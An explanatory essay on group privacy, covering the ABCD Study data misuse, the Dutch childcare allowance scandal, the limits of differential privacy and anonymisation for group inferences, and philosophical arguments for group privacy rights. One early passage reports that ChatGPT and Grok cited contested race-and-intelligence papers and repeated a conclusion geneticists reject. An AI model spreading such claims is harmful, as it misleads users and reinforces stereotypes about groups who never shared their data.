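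The study's leaders decided not to tell the families, partly to spare them distress. They wrote to the families only after McIntire's article appeared, and stressed in the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* that no identifying information had got out. McIntire counted at least 16 papers from the children's data. In *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the study's scientists reply that Pesta himself published none using ABCD data, and that the person he shared it with posted material in fringe outlets. This only partly conflicts with McIntire's count, which covers the whole group's papers.

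This is also the closest thing to a documented group harm involving current AI models. ChatGPT and Grok cite some of the papers when people ask about race and intelligence, and in January 2026 Grok referred X users to the research more than two dozen times. The models repeated a conclusion that geneticists reject, without inferring anything about the children themselves, and an order to delete the dataset does not cover the models. Social media posts drawing on the papers have had millions of views. Nobody has measured whether anyone was treated worse as a result.

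### Dutch parents with a second nationality

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Over many years it wrongly accused thousands of them of fraud and demanded the money back, which drove many into debt. Officials and software both used nationality to flag parents for suspected fraud.

The Dutch data protection authority found that in 2014 the country's tax office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationality. In May 2018 the office still held them for 1.4 million people, as the NL Times reported in *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The office used these records when choosing families to investigate, and its risk system used them to classify applications automatically, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines.

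In a separate case, the authority examined a fraud blacklist that covered taxpayers in general. Staff had instructions to weigh people's nationality and appearance (WTOP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Other warning signs included gifts to mosques, and high healthcare bills combined with an Eastern European-sounding surname (DutchNews.nl, 2025). These rules are group inferences that require no machine learning.

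Such scoring can produce data that seem to confirm it. In an invented example, 1,000 families have two nationalities and 1,000 have one, and 5% of each group have made a mistake on their forms. If inspectors check half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will find about 25 mistakes among the dual nationals and 5 among the others. Anyone who later trains a model on those cases without correcting for the number of checks will find that dual nationality appears to predict mistakes.

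Parents had to give the tax office information to get the allowance, so consent played no part. The second nationalities the office held were usually correct, but the data protection authority objected that the office did not need them and that using them was discriminatory. This objection worked because the office had recorded nationality explicitly. It would be harder to make against a model that picked out the same families by surname and neighbourhood.

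In December 2021 the authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). The government had resigned over the scandal earlier that year. Parents whom the ministry recognises as victims receive at least €30,000.

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had received this compensation without being victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. The mistake delayed help for the real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Some families had also lost their children to foster care. The government had promised to review all of those cases, but in September it emerged that the review would not go ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede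 bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

### Harms that people expect

The Dutch case shows that people can lose a public benefit because of an inference about their group. Genetic research has so far led more to worry about insurance prices than to actual changes in them.

*Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* reports interviews from 2015 and 2016 with 60 specialists, nearly all American. The interviewers described an imaginary study of a million Americans' genes, medical records and daily habits, and asked what the specialists would tell their own families about its benefits and risks. Over half raised economic harm. They thought health insurers and employers were unlikely to discriminate, mainly because US law forbids it, but were less sure about life, disability and long-term care insurers, which the law does not cover. Those who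 discussed these policies split about evenly between calling the risk low or theoretical and calling it real. One said that no negative consequences had yet appeared.

More than three-quarters of the specialists interviewed talked about harm to groups or to participants' dignity, and about 60% of those did so before the interviewers brought up families or communities. The specialists used "dignitary harm" to mean the use of someone's samples for purposes she finds objectionable, even if nothing else happens to her. Group harm meant findings that reflect badly on a population, often by reinforcing an existing stereotype. Both can come from research that the participants' consent allows, without any data breach. One lawyer advised people who worry about researchers drawing conclusions about groups to think about it before they join, because nobody can prevent it afterwards.

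The specialists disagreed about how likely group harm was. One said that people "don't need research to discriminate", and another thought a study drawing on every community would not single any out. Many others took the danger seriously, and a striking number cited the Havasupai. One thought objectionable uses could stop research in some communities for a very long time. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and they come from a narrow group in which 49 of the 60 people were white and two were American Indian or Alaska Native. The interviews also predate current AI.

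Some newer fears involve prosecution. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and Texas law rewards people who report one. Lewis, Clayton and colleagues describe in *Navigating data sharing in research* how this affects studies that share medical records. They also report that the Department of Justice has subpoenaed identifying patient information from clinics that provide gender-affirming care. These subpoenas are for people's own records, so they belong with the leaks. Prosecution based on a model's guess, such as a pregnancy that InferPriv's reader inferred from travel messages, remains hypothetical. There is better evidence that fear deters people from joining research, because enrolment is lower in states with restrictive abortion policies.

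Research on AI that guesses sexual orientation raises a similar fear. In *Growing Ethical Concerns on Group Harm in 'Data-Centric' Research* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Sara Meeder, who runs research protections at a New York hospital, says such research could be used to out people who were never in the study. Federal rules tell US ethics boards not to count the long-range effects of new knowledge as risks, so the boards have little reason to stop it. Kusterbeck also quotes the bioethicist Maya Sabatello, whose deaf participants feared that others would use their data to eliminate their community. Many deaf people who sign do not regard deafness as a disability, so a successful treatment could look to them like a loss.

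### What a group loses when nobody studies it

The Havasupai had asked for an inference about their group. They wanted to know why so many of them had diabetes, and the first result, that genes probably were not the cause, was useful. A group that refuses all research also gives up answers like this.

Indigenous people make up less than 0.05% of participants in genetic studies worldwide, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members. To see what that can mean for a diagnosis, suppose that 1% of a group carries a harmful gene variant and that a study of 100,000 people includes 50 from the group, which is 0.05%. The chance that the study contains no carrier from the group is

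$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

With 1,000 participants from the group, the chance of missing the variant falls to about 1 in 23,000. If the variant is rare elsewhere, the smaller study will probably miss it. A doctor who later finds it in a patient may be unable to tell whether it is dangerous.

Models can still make inferences about a group that refuses to share its data, and a model trained on other people may make more mistakes about the group's members. Lewis and colleagues expect the people most exposed to changes in the law to decline research most often, and so to benefit least from it. Protective measures can also reduce the benefits. When the researchers' network, eMERGE, left abortion and gender-care codes out of the records it collected, it gave up data that might have helped patients who receive that care.

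Tighter security burdens everyone who uses the data. In spring 2025 Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, went to download ABCD data for a new project and found that a demanding federal security standard now covered the children's genetic information. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, describes his case as one example of a wider slowdown.

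Taking part does not guarantee a benefit. One of the 60 specialists, who studies historically disadvantaged populations, doubted that even a million-person study would include enough Indigenous participants to support reliable conclusions about them. This specialist wanted vulnerable populations to have their own cohorts alongside the national one and to control what researchers do with the data. Another pointed out that low-income participants may not be able to afford the treatments that result.

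## Why do individual consent, anonymisation and differential privacy not prevent it?

The parents in the ABCD Study had agreed to take part, and researchers received their children's data without names. Privacy rules have relied on consent and anonymity since the 1970s. Computer scientists later added differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. All three protect the people who supply data, but an inference about a group also applies to members who supplied none. The inference is just as effective when the suppliers are protected.

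### A willing minority

The American retailer Target wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A few had revealed it by joining the company's baby shower registry. Analysts identified what set those women's shopping apart, then searched all the other customers' records for similar purchases. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) use this case to illustrate the "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people who disclose a trait expose everyone who shares the visible habits that go with it. They add that one person's refusal matters less as the people who consent come closer to a representative sample.

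For the simplest group inference, the share of a group that has some trait, a standard formula shows how small the minority can be. If a share p has the trait, and n randomly chosen members reveal whether they do, then 95% of the time the estimate will fall within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true share. Suppose that 30% of a group of 100,000 people have the trait.

| Members who agree | Share who refuse | Margin of error |
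|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 99.8% | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 99.98% | 20 points |

The formula does not include the group's size, so 1,000 volunteers would give an equally accurate estimate for a group of ten million. Even if 99% of members refuse, outsiders can estimate the share to within 3 percentage points. The margin of error would widen to 20 points only if all but about 20 people refused.

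A model has to learn which clues go with a trait, so it needs data on enough people who have it. If only 1% of people have the trait, a random thousand will include about ten of them, which is probably too few to learn much about their shopping. Refusing to share data therefore protects people better when the trait is rare, as long as the volunteers are a random sample. A registry removes that protection because everyone in it has the trait. That is why the 200 carriers in the registry example were enough, as were the few women on Target's list.

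Refusal is seldom random, though, and people with something to hide are more likely to refuse. Suppose that 2% of people without the trait volunteer but only 1% of people with it. The trait will appear in about 18% of volunteers instead of the true 30%. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias. Selective refusal therefore hides the true rate until an analyst learns from another source that people with the trait are half as likely to volunteer. The analyst can then recover the rate by doubling the observed odds.

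Refusing to take part can also backfire when nearly everyone else takes part, because the refusal is itself evidence about the person. If 30% of a workforce is ill, and 90% of the healthy but only 60% of the ill answer a health survey, then 63% of those who don't answer are ill.

Survey researchers have long tried to reduce selective refusal, and one of their methods shows how protecting individuals can help a group inference. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes this method, randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each respondent privately flips a coin. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. A yes proves little about her, because a quarter of people without the trait also say yes. But if 30% have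 the trait, about 40% of all answers will be yes, and the analyst can subtract 25 points and double the result to get back to 30%. With 1,000 respondents the margin of error is about 6 points, roughly what 200 truthful answers would give. Because people who would have refused can now answer safely, the analyst can estimate the group's rate.

Barocas and Nissenbaum want to keep consent. They point out that in medicine a patient sees a consent form only after an ethics board has judged the study worth its risks, while online, clicking "agree" makes almost any practice permissible. Medicine is a less reassuring model for group inferences than for other risks, because under US rules those boards should not count the long-range effects of new knowledge among a study's risks.

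### Hiding in a crowd

Anonymisation became more elaborate after Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in hospital records using only his birth date, sex and postcode. Six people in Cambridge had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his postcode. In 1998 she and Pierangela Samarati proposed a remedy called k-anonymity, which requires every record in a dataset to match at least k − 1 others on all the details an outsider could look up. The data's owner does this by blurring those details, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges.

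Fioretto and colleagues give an example with eight state employees, in which k is 4:

| Postcode begins with | Age | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 60–70 | 797, 755, 767, 775 |
| 30 | 30–40 | 650, 590, 597, 613 |

Marcia is one of the four people in the second row. Nobody can tell which score is hers, but all four fall in the band that American lenders call "fair", so anyone who knows she is in the data knows her band. K-anonymity hides which record belongs to whom, but that gives little protection when everyone in the group shares the sensitive trait.

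A larger crowd hides Marcia's record better and also makes the conclusion about people like her more reliable. If four out of four people share a trait, the true share among similar people could still be under half. If 950 out of 1,000 share it, and they are a fair sample, the true share is within about 1.4 points of 95%. Outsiders can then apply that figure to anyone who fits the description, whether or not they are in the data.

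Later methods require variety within each crowd. One of them, ℓ-diversity, caps each sensitive value at a fraction 1/ℓ of a crowd. *Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) lets the data's owner set a separate cap for each value, such as a strict one for HIV and a loose one for flu. But no cap can be lower than the value's share of the whole dataset. If 30% of the people in the data have a condition, the best such a method can do is make each person in the data look 30% likely to have it, which still reveals the group's rate.

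Organisations can also act on an inference without knowing anyone's name. Barocas and Nissenbaum note that a company can recognise the same browser at each visit and decide what to show its owner. The company also does not need to match that person to a medical file if it can estimate the likelihood of an illness from the data it already has.

### What differential privacy guarantees

K-anonymity can also fail when someone combines two datasets. Suppose Marcia is also a client of a credit-advice firm that publishes its own 4-anonymous table. Only one score, 613, appears for her age and area in both tables, so it must be hers. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what someone can learn about a contributor even from combined releases.

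The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure K gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[K(D') \in S]$$

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, such as a published count above 50. The probability with her record in the data and the probability without it may differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The procedure has to be random, because an exact count would rise by one whenever she joined. Data owners usually add noise, and for a count the typical error is about 1/ε, or 10 people if ε is 0.1.

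A small ε gives strong protection. At 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so if an insurer would have had a 10% chance of turning her down without her record, the chance with it is at most about 11%. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) translates ε into a limit on how often an outsider can detect that a person's record is in the data. Suppose the outsider's test wrongly flags 5% of people whose records are absent. If ε is 1, the test can detect at most 13.6% of those whose records are present. If ε is 3, the limit is about 100%, which is no protection by this measure.

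Organisations have used values of ε from 0.1 to more than 10, according to *Enforcing Demographic Coherence*. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* reports that experts agreed ε is not an adequate measure of risk unless it is close to zero. Warner's coin method has an ε of about 1.1, since a yes is three times as likely from someone with the trait as from someone without it.

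Within these limits, the guarantee is strong. It holds no matter what else an outsider knows or later finds out, and if an organisation publishes several results from the same data, their ε values add up.

### What happens to 200 people at once

Differential privacy has a property with the unfortunate name of group privacy, which has nothing to do with whether groups have rights. It says that if one person has a guarantee of ε, then k people together have a guarantee of kε. For an ε of 0.1, the bound loosens like this:

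| People | Joint ε | Largest factor | Highest possible probability of an event that had a 1% chance without their data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 100% |
| 200 | 20 | 485 million | 100% |

For a group of 200 people, the bound is too weak to be useful in practice. A particular release may still reveal little about them, but differential privacy no longer guarantees this. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, expected the bound to "disintegrate" as groups grow, because the purpose of a statistical database is to disclose facts about large groups.

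The registry could protect its 200 members jointly by lowering each person's ε to 0.005, which gives the group a joint ε of 1. This would also help carriers who never joined, because outsiders cannot learn much about carriers from a release that would look much the same without any of the registry's data. But the typical error in a count would then be about 200 people, as large as the registry itself, so researchers could learn almost nothing from the counts.

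In practice, data owners choose an ε that preserves the patterns in the data. In Wang and colleagues' example, a hospital database reports how many women live at a certain postcode and how many of them have HIV, adding noise to each count with an ε of 0.1. The true counts are 100 and 99. An outsider divides the second noisy count by the first and concludes that Alice, who lives there, very probably has HIV. Removing Alice's record would hardly change this conclusion. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the ratio is typically off by about 20 percentage points for 100 women and about 2 for 1,000, so the noise gives less protection in larger groups.

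In a larger demonstration, researchers predicted the ethnicity of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from 2010 census figures, with and without the noise that differential privacy adds. The predictions were about equally accurate. The researchers considered this a failure to protect privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, by Bun and his co-signatories, criticised the study and counted the result as a success, because the noise had hidden individual answers and kept the pattern. Both sides accept that differential privacy did not stop the inference.

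Kifer, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy does not prevent such inferences. One of their examples is inferring sexual orientation from Facebook likes. They also mention secrets that many people's data share, such as genetic data, since a person's genome contains information about her relatives.

### Why useful data must teach something about outsiders

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) uses the example of a smoker called Mary to explain why the definition permits this. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. They go up whether or not she took part, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding may also help her by giving her a reason to quit. Differential privacy is meant to ensure that any harm to Mary comes only from the study's conclusions.

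Dalenius's goal, that nobody should learn anything new about an individual from a database, would have ruled out such harms too. Dwork and Naor showed why this is impossible for any useful database. Suppose Terry Gross's exact height is a secret, and an outsider knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If someone uses a database to publish the average heights of women by nationality, the outsider can work out her height, even if she is not in the database.

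Their proof generalises the trick. A useful database lets its users learn something they could not have guessed. Someone who knows the data can use that information as a key to encrypt a secret about a person, then give the encrypted message to an outsider, who can read it only with access to the database. No method of protecting a useful database can prevent this, because, as Dwork and Naor put it, "the obstacle is usefulness itself".

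They admit that such an outsider is "arguably contrived". Wang and colleagues object that real people would already have learned something from the supposedly harmless clue. Anyone who hears that a man has had ten times as many HIV tests as average will draw conclusions before looking up the average. Wang and colleagues also describe cases where a publisher could limit harmful inferences and still release useful data. For example, a table might show which diseases respond to a drug without letting anyone work back from a patient's response to her disease.

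The theorem shows that a useful database cannot rule out every disclosure. It does not settle whether a publisher can prevent a particular one, such as which purchases reveal carriers of a gene variant. But the publisher cannot hide that pattern if it is the finding the researchers want to publish. Mary's case is like this, because publishing the finding that smoking causes cancer also discloses that smokers are at higher risk.

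### Is it a breach of privacy?

Defenders of differential privacy conclude that an inference about someone breaches her privacy only if her own data caused it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) argues this from a case like that of Mr S, a smoker too young to have been in the cancer study. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (Cohen, Altman and colleagues, 2024) argues that anonymity rules should follow the same principle, so that a release never counts as related to people whose data it did not use.

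Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, make the fullest case for this view. Most of them worked at the US Census Bureau, which had adopted differential privacy, and they were answering critics who had called for a moratorium on it. They accept that an inference can do harm, but they treat the harm as a separate policy question. If the bureau learned that foreign intelligence agencies were using one of its products to manipulate American elections, it would probably withdraw the product, even though no confidential answer had leaked. In their view, mixing this decision with the measurement of leaks would endanger the scientific value of public data.

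One kind of group fact does count as a breach. If a release shows that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in a postcode have cancer, it has exposed those ten men. Differential privacy is consistent with this view, since an ε of 0.1 would still give ten people meaningful joint protection. But the mathematics sets no group size above which a finding counts as a fact about a population rather than a breach.

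Critics reply that the data's publisher can prevent inferences that the individual cannot. An early paper on differential privacy argued that a person cannot control what other people's records reveal about her, even if she retreats to a mountaintop cave. Wang and colleagues answer that the publisher still decides what to release, and that people hand over their data trusting the publisher to protect them. *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Han and Wang, calls inferences from other people's records non-independent reasoning and argues that accurate ones can disclose private information.

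*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) adds that some group facts differ from the link between smoking and cancer. Suppose an advertiser learns that an audience of science-fiction readers has an unusually high rate of cancer. This describes the health of those particular people, not an effect of the books. The advertiser sees this finding, but the readers never do. The paper therefore replaces differential privacy with attribute privacy, which protects facts about the whole audience. Such a rule would make medical research difficult, but advertisers have a weaker case that what they learn is valuable.

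In *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024) point out that most people want to know how likely a stranger is to guess something about them, while differential privacy tells them how much their own participation changes that chance. The paper advises policymakers to ask people which threats worry them and, if differential privacy doesn't cover those threats, to add rules on how organisations may use the data. It also warns against using differential privacy to justify invasive data collection.

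### What follows if each side is right

If the defenders are right, the registry would do everything privacy requires by releasing its data with differential privacy. At an ε of 1, a count of how many of the 200 carriers buy a certain medicine would be off by about one person, so the firm could still learn the pattern. Protection for the 640 carriers who never joined would then depend on rules about what insurers may do with the pattern, and on the decision whether to publish at all. Where no such rules exist, meeting the defenders' definition would not protect these carriers, but the registry could still describe the release to the public as private.

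Tests that follow this definition also overlook such people by design. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* tests for harmful predictions by splitting a dataset at random, training a predictor on one half and checking whether it treats the two halves differently. A predictor that correctly identified every carrier in the country would pass, because it would do equally well on both halves. The experts on synthetic data likewise agreed that it makes sense to compare an attacker's success on people inside and outside the dataset. By that comparison, a model that guesses a diagnosis correctly for 82% of contributors and 80% of outsiders looks much safer than one that does so for 82% and 30%, although the first model exposes far more people.

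If the critics are right, a publisher that meets the definition of differential privacy must also consider what its results reveal about groups, and sometimes withhold accurate findings. Withholding a pattern from the insurer that wants to charge carriers more also withholds it from the heart clinic that wants to offer them a test. Someone must also choose which facts are too sensitive to publish, and an agency with that power could suppress findings that are merely embarrassing.

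The defenders seem right about the definition, because a measure of how much a person risks by taking part is useful, and it would stop being useful if it counted every scientific discovery as a loss. But the critics are right about what an organisation may promise. A registry that tells its members "your privacy is protected" should add that outsiders may still learn things about people like them, including their relatives.

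The Havasupai wanted research on diabetes but objected to research on their origins. Differential privacy cannot allow the first study and prevent the second, whatever the value of ε, and no single member could have stopped either study by refusing to take part.

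## Can a group have a right to privacy of its own?

The Havasupai could object to the migration research as a tribe, because they had a council to act for them. Some philosophers think that less organised groups, even ones that exist only in a company's database, can have a similar claim. They call this group privacy, a term that also names an unrelated property of differential privacy. In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) ask whether theorists can move from "their" privacy, that of a group's members, to "its" privacy, that of the group itself.

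A hypothetical case makes the answers easier to compare. A supermarket trains a model on the purchases of 200 customers who joined its baby registry last year. It then runs the model on 50,000 other women in its loyalty scheme, 1,000 of whom are pregnant. The model flags 70% of the pregnant women and 1% of the rest, or 700 women correctly and 490 wrongly. About 59% of the 1,190 women flagged are pregnant, but none of the 1,190 told the supermarket whether they were. The supermarket posts them all coupons for cots and sells a list of their names to a recruitment agency, which quietly stops offering them jobs.

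### The right to huddle

In the 1970s the American legal scholar Edward Bloustein wrote about a "right to huddle", named after the way American football players gather before a play to agree their tactics. He observed that people need to confide in others to do most things that matter to them, such as loving someone, getting legal advice or organising politically. Confiding means giving up some individual privacy, and people will do it only if they trust the others to keep the secret. He therefore argued that the law should protect confidences, as it does when it keeps private conversations between spouses out of court testimony. Bloustein regarded this as a right of the individuals who confide.

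The huddle also shows that a group may need to keep a secret only from certain people. The team loses nothing if television viewers hear the plan, as long as its opponents don't hear it in time to use it.

A common objection is that secrecy also protects wrongdoing, since a family's privacy can hide domestic abuse. The women on the supermarket's list face a simpler difficulty: they have confided nothing to one another, so they have no shared secret to protect.

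### Groups made by sorting

Luciano Floridi's chapter in Taylor and colleagues takes up the old question of whether groups exist or are only names for collections of individuals. Twenty people can form more than a million different groups, and nothing about the people themselves determines which of these count. Floridi argues that this depends on the purpose of whoever is grouping them. A doctor studying a rare disease groups Bob with Carol because both have it, while someone interested in gender groups Carol with Alice. People design groups by choosing which features to look at, but the facts limit who can belong, since Bob either has the disease or does not.

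One of Floridi's examples is a retailer that wants to reach all the pregnant women in Oxford. The retailer's interest in these women makes them a group. If the retailer then breaches the group's privacy, the group has a right to redress. Nobody has to prove beforehand that the women were a group, because the retailer has already treated them as one. The women may never learn of the profiling, but if they do, it gives them a basis for acting together.

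Floridi explains how a group could hold a right by comparing it to a pile of books. Sceptics think rights belong only to individuals, just as each book has an author but the pile does not. Moderates think a group has a right only because its members do, in the way that the pile is flammable only because the books are. Since 2015, a California law has let minors delete their own posts, which fits the moderate view because each minor holds the right. Floridi thinks some rights belong only to the whole group, much as the pile is too heavy for one person to lift although no single book is. His example is a private funeral, where it would be odd to say that each mourner separately has a right to the privacy of the occasion.

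He also argues that such a right protects identity, because information about a person or group is part of what makes them who they are. Taking it is therefore more like kidnapping than trespass. For this idea he borrows the phrase "inviolate personality" from Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article on privacy.

The funeral example is convincing, but the mourners know each other and have chosen to gather, unlike the women on the list. The sorting shows whom the supermarket targeted, but not that those women have a right as a group. It is also unclear which group would hold the right. If the group is the pregnant women, it includes the 300 whom the model missed and excludes the 490 whom it wrongly flagged. If the group is everyone on the list, the supermarket changes who holds the right whenever it adjusts the model.

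Floridi supports his argument with an American class action over Electrolux clothes dryers that allegedly could catch fire, in which the lawsuit defined the group of eligible owners. But each owner had her own complaint, and the lawsuit only pooled them. The group's right was therefore like the flammability of a pile of books, which the pile has only because each book is flammable.

### An identity that no member owns

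Brent Mittelstadt extends Floridi's argument to groups that algorithms create. He calls these ad hoc groups, and one may last only as long as someone is using it to answer a question.

Mittelstadt's argument starts from the way a scoring system judges a borrower by features she shares with others. The meaning of those features depends on what everyone who shares them does. If one member of the group defaults on a loan, the system may raise the estimated risk for all the others, including people it has not yet scored. The group therefore has a profile that affects every member, though no member owns it. Mittelstadt counts this profile as the group's identity and concludes that the group has an interest in nobody changing it without permission. The group cannot defend that interest, but he thinks that to have a right it need only be a moral patient, meaning something that others can wrong.

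He considers a strong version of this right, which would give the group control over what companies conclude about it. He thinks a more moderate version is feasible, in which a company would have to keep people informed about the groups it has put them in.

An objector can accept everything about the loans and still deny that the group has a right of its own, because each borrower pays for other people's defaults and can complain about that as an individual. The right is also extremely broad, since any unwanted change to the profile breaches it, even if the only result is a badly chosen advertisement. Most epidemiological studies change the profile of some group. Mittelstadt accepts that other interests can outweigh the right, but with a right this broad, nearly every case would depend on that weighing. He also says that if ad hoc groups turn out not to hold rights, the same protections could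 rest on the rights of members or on the duties of companies.

### Harm to a group, with a regulator to speak for it

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero calls for a collective dimension of data protection, concerned less with identity than with harm. Asgarinia (2024), in *Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information*, summarises Mantelero's view of group privacy as a right to limit the harm that invasive and discriminatory data processing can do to the group itself. Because people grouped by an algorithm rarely know each other and so cannot organise, Mantelero would have data protection authorities represent their common interest and assess risky projects before they begin.

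This is closer to a working institution than anything in Floridi's chapter. Its weakness is that the authority decides what counts as harm to the group, and may decide late, as the Dutch authority did with the tax office's records of second nationality.

### Rights in a "thick" sense

Anuj Puri goes further than Mantelero. His earlier *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that companies can target people through their social and algorithmic groups without learning who they are. This can weaken people's control over their social identity, but a right that protects only identifiable individuals does not cover it. *The group right to privacy in the age of AI* (Puri, 2026) concludes that groups can and should have privacy rights in a "thick" sense, meaning rights that belong to the group as distinct from its members, in addition to any the members hold individually.

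Puri's chapter appeared with a reply by the philosopher John Zerilli. According to the introduction to *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, Zerilli does not oppose group rights in principle but questions whether their main advocates have made the case for them. Shea (2026), reviewing the book, reports that Zerilli doubts whether groups with no awareness of themselves can be moral patients. Mittelstadt's argument also depends on the claim that they can.

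Shea quotes Puri's conclusion that "Either we all live in a private world, or no one does." This is partly right, but it does not show that the group itself holds a right to privacy. Priscilla Regan argued in 1995 that technology and markets make it hard for anyone to have privacy unless everyone has a similar minimum. The supermarket's model supports her argument, since 200 volunteers exposed 700 other women. But vaccination also protects people best when nearly everyone has it, and few people would conclude that the population has a right to health separate from the rights of its members.

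### Secrets and inferences

Michele Loi and Markus Christen think the debate conflates two kinds of privacy. One is the secrecy that Bloustein described, which they call "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas" privacy. Suppose four friends go to Las Vegas and each tells the others something she has never told anyone. Each secret is no longer private to one friend, because the other three know it, but no one outside the group knows any of the secrets. The group's privacy therefore differs from the sum of its members' privacy. Loi and Christen agree with Floridi that such a group may have a right to privacy as a group.

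Loi and Christen call the other kind inferential privacy. A person or group has more of it when others can validly infer less about their sensitive features from the available data. They argue that nobody can have an absolute right to this. With such a right, smokers could have vetoed the research that linked smoking to cancer, which would have harmed everyone who might smoke later. People also cannot help drawing some conclusions, such as that a friend has lost her job, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Loi and Christen allow at most a limited right, to as much inferential privacy as others can provide without unreasonable burden.

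In their view, this limited right would belong to individuals. Members of an algorithmic group may have similar interests, but they have no common plan and nobody to exercise a right for them. If they organise, they become the sort of group that can hold rights.

This is awkward for the women on the list, who would probably organise only after finding out about the recruitment agency, so the group would acquire its right after the harm. The right also depends heavily on what counts as an "unreasonable cost", and Loi and Christen admit that the right's boundaries will often be unclear. Still, their distinction explains why Floridi is persuasive about the funeral but not about the retailer.

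### Four conditions

In the most systematic test of this question, Asgarinia distinguishes two ways a group could hold a right. Its members could hold it jointly, as residents might hold a right to live in a beautiful town, or the group could hold it as a single body, as a trade union does. She takes two conditions for each from the literature on group rights, and argues that groups formed by clustering algorithms meet none of them.

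| Who would hold the right | Condition | What meets it | Why a cluster fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members jointly | The right protects something that no member could possibly miss out on | Living in a cultured society | An attacker may still learn about one member when the group's pattern is secret |
| Members jointly | Members know that they belong | Speakers of a language | Shoppers do not know that a model has grouped them |
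| The group as a body | The right protects something that people can only enjoy together | Sharing in artistic life | One person can enjoy the privacy alone, as she can enjoy clean air |
| The group as a body | The group has interests of its own and survives changes in membership | A church or football club | A change of membership makes a different cluster |

The conditions are not equally good. For the first, Asgarinia imagines a company that encrypts its model so that nobody can read the pattern, but an attacker queries the model and infers something about one person. An anonymous reviewer objected that this shows only a loss of individual privacy. Asgarinia replies that the attacker has inferred a group characteristic about that person, who has therefore missed out on the group's protection. But an attacker who can do this to one member can presumably do it to the others, in which case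 the protection has failed for everyone.

The condition about awareness is also doubtful. Residents who don't know that a factory has poisoned their water still share an interest, as residents, in clean water. They need to know about the poison to complain, but they had the interest all along.

The condition about surviving change seems to rule out a right that belongs to the cluster itself. If the supermarket reruns its model next month, some women will drop off the list and others will join it. The result is a series of lists, not a continuing body whose interests the supermarket could have damaged. A football club, in contrast, can lose every player and still have a reputation to defend.

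Asgarinia still thinks there are limits on what the supermarket may do. She relies on the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that we have special obligations to people who are particularly vulnerable to our actions. The analysts who built the model would have a duty to restrict access to its findings, for example by encrypting them, wherever others are likely to use them to do harm. Her main example is a government that learns which shopping habits are associated with being gay and denies jobs to people with those habits.

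Her proposal needs no right-holder, but it leaves the supermarket's own analysts to decide who is vulnerable. She also claims that her duty cannot conflict with public health, because a discriminatory use of health data would defeat the purpose of public health. That doesn't follow, because the heart clinic and the insurer in the registry example wanted the same list.

### Ignorance, waiver and the rights of members

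Whether a cluster that does not know it exists can hold a right depends partly on what rights are for. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over other people's duties, so a cluster with no awareness cannot have one. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, so babies have rights although they know nothing about them. A cluster could therefore hold a right without knowing it, but only if it had interests that differ from those of the women in it, and nobody has identified such an interest.

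Waiver is harder, because the women would disagree. Some who are pregnant may want the coupons, while a woman who has told nobody may object even to receiving an envelope. If a majority could waive the right, that majority could consent to exposing the others. If waiver required every woman's agreement, each would have a veto. If nobody could waive it, the right would amount to a ban, which does not need a right-holder.

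Mittelstadt suggests that companies could use the interests of a group's members, such as an interest in accurate classification, to work out what the group would want. But the woman who has told nobody does not share that interest, because she would prefer to be among the 300 the model missed.

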